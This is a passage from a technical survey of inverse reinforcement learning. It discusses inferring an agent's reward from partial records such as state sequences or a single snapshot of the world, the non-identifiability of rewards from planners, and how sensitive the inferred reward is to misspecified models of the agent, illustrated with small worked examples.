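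Seeing where the agent started solves the problem. If it started at A, an odd number of changes means that it ended at B. This happens on three quarters of the paths when $\Delta = 2.20$ and on one quarter when $\Delta = -2.20$.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski acknowledge that some summaries make inference impossible and recommend using expert knowledge or experiments to identify them. The definition of Skalse and colleagues suggests a simple experiment, in which the observer simulates agents with quite different rewards before collecting any data and checks whether their records differ. This can show that a kind of record is useless, but it can't show that one is good enough, because there are always rewards the observer hasn't tried.

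### States without actions

The list has no entry for an observer who sees the agent's states correctly but not its actions. In the two-place world, not seeing the actions makes no difference, because every change of place reveals the action. But if Alice can reach the same junction by car or on foot, a record of the junctions she passes doesn't show which she prefers.

The actions may matter less if the reward depends only on the state. Maximum-entropy fitting, for example, then needs only the features of the states the agent visited. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) proves that, under this assumption, maximum-likelihood IRL has an equivalent formulation for records without actions, and the paper's algorithm still works. For the same kind of reward, *IQ-Learn* (2021) derives a different objective that also doesn't use the agent's actions.

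When actions have random outcomes, a record that omits the actions is a weaker guide to the agent's choices because, like feature averages, it shows only where the agent arrived.

A sequence of states ranks between error-free paths and the two incomplete kinds of observation. Deleting the actions from a full path leaves its sequence of states, which is enough to calculate all the averages of state features and to simulate the reports of any sensor that reacts only to the state.

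Some methods use even less information than the sequence of states. *f-IRL* (2020) learns a reward on states by adjusting it until the predicted share of time in each state matches the agent's. But as *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) points out, two different policies can produce identical shares. In the two-place world, an agent that leaves A with probability 0.3 and stays at B with probability 0.9 also spends three quarters of its time at B in the long run. It changes place on only 15% of its steps, compared with 37.5% for the soft-optimal agent. An observer could see this difference in the sequence of states but not in the shares.

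### A single snapshot of the world

The smallest record in the literature is one look at the world after the agent has finished. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A household robot that finds an intact vase in the middle of a busy room can infer that its owner has been walking around it. They describe this as an instance of IRL from summary data, with a $\sigma$ that keeps only the last state. The likelihood adds up every past that could have led there:

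$$P(s_{\text{last}}|\theta) = \sum_{\text{paths ending in } s_{\text{last}}} P(\text{path}|\theta).$$

The method assumes a soft-optimal person and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. It updates the weights by averaging the changes that each possible past implies, counting each past in proportion to its probability. It computes this average by sweeping through the states one time step at a time, so it doesn't have to list the pasts.

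A snapshot reveals more when the world preserves more of the past. In the two-place world, the agent's last place is B with probability 3/4 whether it has taken one step or a thousand, so a snapshot gives exactly as much information as observing one step. A vase preserves more of the past because it stays broken once it breaks. If an owner who didn't care about the vase would break it on one walk in twenty, it would survive fifty walks only 8% of the time, so finding it intact after fifty walks is evidence of about 13 to 1 that the owner avoids it.

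Shah and colleagues tested this in small simulated rooms. The robot's instruction, such as going to a purple door, left out something the person cared about. They compared their method with three others: following the instruction alone, penalizing any change to the observed features, and penalizing actions that make states harder to reach. The table shows which methods produced the desired behaviour when the robot knew where the person had started.

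| Test | Instruction alone | Penalize changes | Penalize lost options | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Moving toy train on the way | no | no | yes | yes |
| Apples to collect, no instruction | no | no | no | yes |
| Train needs batteries, full instruction | yes | with a small penalty | with a small penalty | yes |
| Train needs batteries, partial instruction | no | no | no | yes |
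| Vase far from the person's route | no | yes | yes | no |

The successes don't mean the method found the true reward. In the battery test, the snapshot showed a running train and one battery fewer than at the start. The person might have wanted to run the train or to get rid of batteries, and the method inferred some of both. It also gave a small positive weight to carpets, only because most routes to the door crossed one. Neither error affected the robot's behaviour in these rooms.

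The last row shows the same gap as error-free paths, which leave the reward uncertain at places the agent never visits. The person's shortest route went nowhere near the vase, so the intact vase was no evidence that the person cared about it, and the robot walked straight through it. When the robot was unsure where the person had started, it considered routes on which a careless person would have broken the vase. The intact vase then suggested that the person had taken care, so the robot avoided it. This uncertainty improved the result only because the person did value the vase.

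The observer must also decide how long the person has been acting. If he assumes too short a time, almost any goal could have produced the snapshot. If he assumes too long a time, he can still tell what the person avoids but may misjudge what the person wants. For example, two apples in the basket after a few steps suggest an eager picker, but an observer who assumes a hundred steps would think the person hardly cares about apples.

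Shah and colleagues call their assumptions of known dynamics and hand-written features unrealistic. A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), samples possible pasts by simulating backwards from the observed state, instead of summing over all of them. In simulated robot-control tasks, a few states from a well-trained policy were enough to recover fairly good performance. According to the paper, such information can't completely replace other ways of specifying a reward.

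With this method, the observer also infers preferences only from features of the snapshot that the person's past actions explain. People prefer air with oxygen in it, but the observer would not infer that preference from the oxygen in the air, because nobody put it there.

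## What all four kinds assume about how the agent chooses

Every likelihood so far contains $\pi_R$, the policy that an agent with reward $R$ would follow. To calculate it, the observer needs a model of how the agent plans, how random its choices are, and how much weight it gives to later rewards. A better record of the agent's behaviour can't replace this model, because different agents can behave the same way.

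### Four agents with one policy

In the two-place world, the agent's behaviour is fully described by $p = 3/4$, and the formula for $p$ contains the reward only in the combination $\gamma\Delta/\lambda$. Even from perfect data, therefore, the observer can learn only that $\gamma\Delta/\lambda = \ln 3$. He has been able to find $\Delta$ so far because he knew $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. The table shows four agents that behave identically in the original world, and what each would do in two altered versions of it. In the first, A is a trap, so both actions at A leave the agent there. In the second, a toll of 1 is subtracted from the agent's reward whenever it chooses to go to B or stay there.

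| Agent | $\Delta$ | Original world | A is a trap: choice of B at B | Toll of 1: choice of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0.5$, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.20 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| $\gamma = 0.9$, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.22 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| $\gamma = 0.5$, $\lambda = 2$ | 4.39 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| $\gamma = 0.5$, $\lambda = 1$, seeks the worse outcome | −2.20 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The last agent plans as a soft-optimal agent would if all its rewards had the opposite sign. It dislikes B and goes there anyway.

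The trap identifies the agent with the higher discount factor, since that agent gives more weight to being stuck at A for good. The toll separates the other three, but only because the observer knows how much reward the agent loses by paying it. If he knows only its price in money, the third agent can match the first by minding the toll twice as much. If he doesn't know that the agent dislikes paying, the fourth agent can match the first by enjoying it. No change of environment will separate these three agents unless the observer knows something about the reward from another source.

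The agent's choices in this world don't depend on how far ahead it looks, as long as it considers the next place. Both places offer the same options, so its current choice doesn't affect anything after the next step. For the same reason, the observer can't detect a different form of discounting. An agent that divides a reward $t$ steps away by $1 + t$ gives the next reward a weight of one half, just as an agent with $\gamma = 1/2$ does, so the two head for B equally often.

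### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. Their observer knows the environment and the agent's complete policy $\pi$, and wants to split the policy into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which is any function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ fits if $p(R) = \pi$.

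1. Every reward fits. For any $R$, there is a planner that ignores the reward it receives and always returns $\pi$. The policy alone therefore rules out no reward at all.

2. The usual way to choose among explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it.

3. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Applying the planner to the reward in any fitting pair gives $\pi$, so no such pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. Three absurd pairs need little more than $\pi$. For an agent that always goes to B, they describe an agent that wants nothing and goes to B out of habit, one that gets 1 for each act of going to B and never looks past the immediate reward, and one that loses 1 for each such act and always picks the worst action.

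4. If $(p, R)$ fits, so does the pair with the opposite reward $-R$ and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward before using it. Two reversals take only a few extra lines of program, so simplicity gives the observer little reason to prefer a person's reward to its exact opposite.

5. The reasonable pair, the one that people would accept as a fair account of someone's wants and errors, is more complex than the absurd ones.

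Steps 1, 3 and 4 are proofs, given a programming language that can briefly express operations such as a change of sign. Step 5 is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out how much detail a reasonable account needs. Irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods (anchoring), and a full account would have to say why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions. A reasonable split would then contain information that isn't in the policy.

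Step 4 is the most damaging because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. But pairs of "comparable complexity" can still differ enough in length to affect which one an observer favors. The usual simplicity prior halves a program's probability for every extra bit, so a ten-bit difference means odds of about 1,000 to 1. The proof limits the size of the difference but doesn't show which pair is shorter. An observer might therefore get the right sign from a simplicity prior, but only because of the details of the programming language used.

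Anyone who acts on the inferred reward can therefore do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible loss. The observer can't rule out that reward, because every reward fits the person's behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless, because people routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski made one when they assumed that menu users want to find the item quickly. Every method that assumes a strictly optimal or soft-optimal agent also makes one. The question is then which assumptions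 to make and how wrong they can be.

The way the agent reaches its decision is another source of evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player with a very strong hand calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing and mistakenly think he has the better cards. If her decision procedure estimates her chances from the cards and calls when her chances are good, she wants the money. If it estimates them from his confident manner and calls when her chances are poor, she wants to lose. To use this evidence, the observer must also assume that a quantity inside her head stands for her chance of winning.

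### Learning the planner from data

Researchers have modeled particular biases in IRL, but choosing the wrong bias can be as misleading as assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes the student is biased toward immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

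"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" tries to learn the agent's bias along with its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that this is impossible without further assumptions, so the paper makes two. It assumes that the agent plans the same way in similar environments, and that either the observer knows the agent's reward in some of them or the agent is close to optimal.

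The agents were simulated, so their rewards were known. They moved around randomly generated 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty, and their moves sometimes failed. One agent was optimal. Two others discounted the near future too steeply, and one of these didn't anticipate its own lapses. A fourth looked only a few steps ahead. Of the last two, one overestimated the chance that a move would succeed and the other underestimated it. Each agent also had a noisy version that chose actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$.

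Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner, which took a map and a reward and returned a policy. They trained it on the agent's policies, then adjusted the reward until the network's output matched what the agent did. With known rewards, they used 7,000 of the 8,000 policies to train the planner. Without known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and rewards together to fit the data. The score is the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner earns when it plans with the inferred reward. The table averages the published scores over the six agents of each type.

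| How the program models the agent | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 87 | 47 |
| Network, assumes noisy choices | 75 | 85 |
| Network, learns planner from known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Network, starts from optimal and adapts | 87 | 86 |
| Network, adapts without a starting point | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal | 96 | 48 |

Learning the planner did at least as well as the better of the two fixed assumptions in both columns. Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because they thought the gain was small compared with the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner. For the optimal agent, the exact planner scored 98.1% and the program that learned from known rewards scored 86.9%. The exact planner's advantage holds for the agents without noise, but for the noisy ones that planner did far worse than either learned planner, so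 their summary understates how well learning did. An exact planner with the right amount of noise might have beaten both, but the table of results doesn't include one.

The fifth row matters most for an observer who judges his model by its fit, because the version that predicted best inferred an almost worthless reward. This was the network with no starting point, which predicted the optimal agent's moves on new maps with 72% accuracy. The exact planner predicted only 26%, yet its reward was nearly perfect. (Accuracy is low even for a good model because several moves are often equally good.) The network's score was also 2.6% for all twelve agents, which suggests that the inferred reward hardly depended on which agent was observed. Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that ignores its reward has the same property.

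Starting from an optimal planner, which is a normative assumption, prevented this failure. The experiment shows that a weak normative assumption can be enough for simulated agents that share a single bias across thousands of tasks. Real people probably have different biases in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

### Harmless errors and misleading ones

If an observer has to assume something about how the agent chooses, it helps to know which errors in that assumption matter. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider an observer who has unlimited data and finds a reward that fits the data under his model of the agent, while the agent actually follows a different model. They ask whether the inferred reward still has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

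An observer who assumes the agent is strictly optimal has no protection against any error the agent makes. This agrees with the grid experiment, where that assumption gave a score of 8.5% for an agent that was optimal except for noise.

In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the agent picks actions with probability proportional to an exponential of their value under optimal play. This model is much more robust to errors about how the agent chooses. It leads to the right optimal policies whenever the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Suppose an agent is better off at B, and it goes there 90% of the time from A and stays 60% of the time when already at B. The model is wrong about how this agent chooses, but the inferred reward still makes going to B and staying there the best policy.

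The soft-optimal model in this section's table lacks that protection. A soft-optimal agent also values having many options later, so its favourite action may not be the one that earns the most reward.

Under the stricter test, ranking all policies correctly, a wrong temperature is the only error either model tolerates. It multiplies the inferred reward by a positive constant, as in the third row of the table of four agents, so the ranking stays the same. It does matter when weighing the inferred reward against a known cost, as in the toll example. The agent's temperature must also be the same in every state, which isn't true of someone who chooses carefully at work and carelessly at home.

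Being wrong about the discount factor or the environment is more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that, in either case, none of the standard models guarantees even that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies. In the 2022 paper, they presumed that a small error would still leave the inferred reward roughly right, and left that case for later work.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. To compare two rewards, they remove the parts of each that don't affect how it ranks policies, scale what remains to length 1, and take half the length of the difference. This distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. If the assumed discount factor is wrong, however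 close it is to the right one, there are always rewards that fit the behaviour but are at least about 0.5 from the true reward. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the scaled rewards.

The two-place world shows how this can happen. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.50 and the observer assumes 0.51. If the reward may depend on the action, he can choose any values $v$ and find a reward that fits. With $v(A) = 0$ and $v(B) = 1000$, he gets

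| | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
| At A | −1.4 | −510.3 |
| At B | 998.6 | 489.7 |

A soft-optimal agent with this reward and a discount factor of 0.51 goes to B three times in four, as observed. With the true discount factor of 0.50, the huge entries no longer cancel. They leave a penalty of 10 for choosing B, so the agent goes there about once in 7,300 steps.

The observer is misled this badly only if he chooses a very odd reward. If he knows that the reward depends only on the place, the same error in $\gamma$ gives him $\Delta = 2.15$ instead of 2.20. Skalse and Abate note in both papers that restricting the possible rewards may remove such cases, if the true reward satisfies the restriction.

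A restriction doesn't make large errors in $\gamma$ safe. Suppose one road leads to a prize of 1 after one step and another leads to a prize of 2 after three steps, with no forks on the way. An agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$ prefers the near prize by a margin of 0.25 in value. An observer who knows the near prize and assumes $\gamma = 0.9$ will estimate the far prize at 0.89, wrongly ranking it below the near one. If he assumes $\gamma = 0.51$ instead, he will estimate it at 1.96. Large errors are realistic when the agent is a person, since Skalse and Abate point to a wide range of published estimates of how steeply humans discount.

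Their result for the environment is similar. The road takes Alice to the lake nine times in ten and to a car park otherwise. If the observer puts the chance of the lake at 0.89, a bonus of 1,100 at the lake and a penalty of 8,900 at the car park cancel in his calculation, but they actually add 100 to the value of the road. Again, the damage occurs only if the reward depends on where an action leads and includes large values that nearly cancel.

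The 2024 paper also covers small errors in the observed policy itself. In any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, almost opposite rewards can produce almost identical policies. In the two-place world, $\Delta = 0.01$ gives $p = 0.50125$ and $\Delta = -0.01$ gives $p = 0.49875$. An observer would need several hundred thousand steps to tell the two policies apart reliably, although their rewards rank the places in opposite order. The agent gets almost the same reward in both places, though, so it would lose very little by acting on the wrong sign. The distance doesn't reflect how small this loss is, because it scales both rewards to the same length.

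Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL faces a serious challenge as a way to learn what people want. They prove that IRL can't guarantee an accurate reward when the model of the agent is slightly wrong and every reward is possible. They don't show that typical errors are large, and they suggest a more probabilistic analysis as further work.

### When irrational behaviour reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, find that some irrational behaviour reveals more about the reward than rational behaviour does, if the observer models it correctly. In one of their examples, a person stands near a hole, with a reward on either side that is risky to reach. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the two rewards are worth, so the observer learns little about them. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one is larger.

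In a similar case, suppose that an agent going for either of two rewards falls half the time, that a fall gives a reward of −10, and that walking away gives 0. The two rewards are 1 and 4. A strictly optimal agent walks away, and would do so for any rewards below 10. An optimist who puts the risk at one in ten expects $0.9 \cdot 4 - 0.1 \cdot 10 = 2.6$ from the larger reward and goes for it. An observer who knows about the optimism learns which reward is larger and that it is worth more than 1.11. An observer who thinks that the agent judges the risk correctly wrongly concludes that it is worth more than 10.

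The same is true of a soft-optimal agent's randomness, which reveals the size of $\Delta$ only to an observer who knows the temperature.

### Which observers can notice a wrong model

The observer's chance of discovering that his model of the agent is wrong depends on which of the four kinds of observation he has. The chance is lowest with feature averages, because a wrong model can match them as exactly as the right one.

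Knowing the policy does little to test the model of how the agent chooses if the reward may depend on the action. Cao and colleagues' first theorem shows that, for every discount factor and temperature, some reward exactly fits any policy that gives every action a positive probability. If the reward depends only on the place, the policy has to satisfy extra equations, and it often won't if the model is wrong. The observer then has to decide whether to give up his model of the agent or his restriction on the reward.

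A second environment provides a check without that restriction. Rolland and colleagues identify a reward by requiring that the formulas for two agents give the same number for each state and action. Those equations may have no solution, and an observer can use this as a warning. In the two-place world, suppose he sees the first agent's policy both in the original world and with A as a trap. With four equations for the two places and two actions, he can solve for the values only if

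$$\gamma = \frac{\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln 3}{-\ln\big(2(1-q)\big)},$$

where $q \approx 0.842$ is the probability that the agent chooses to stay at B when A is a trap. This gives $\gamma = 0.5$, so an observer who had assumed 0.9 would find out. The temperature has dropped out of the equation, and reversing the sign of the reward along with the planner leaves the policies as they were. He can't discover either of those errors in this way.

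Error-free paths show the order of the agent's choices, so unlike a policy table, they let the observer check whether those choices depend only on the agent's current place. Suppose an agent always spends exactly three steps at B and then one at A. A table of its choices would show that it always leaves A, and that it stays at B two times in three. If the agent really chose by that table, its visits to B would vary in length, and only about 15% of them would last exactly three steps. After a few visits that all last three steps, the observer would realize that the agent is counting, so its choice doesn't depend on its current place alone.

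Noisy observations of the state make all these checks weaker. The agent described earlier leaves A with probability 0.9 and stays at B with probability 0.5, which no reward on places alone can explain. If the observer sees each place exactly, about a hundred steps are enough to show that such a reward doesn't fit. With a sensor that is right 80% of the time, the correlation between successive places appears only about a third as strong, and the observer needs nearly nine times as many steps. The observer must also know how accurate the sensor is, since an error in its assumed accuracy can be mistaken for a trait of the agent.

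With a general summary, the observer can leave part of the record out of the fit and try to predict it. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski did this with the menu users, and their model fitted the users' completion times well but not their eye movements.
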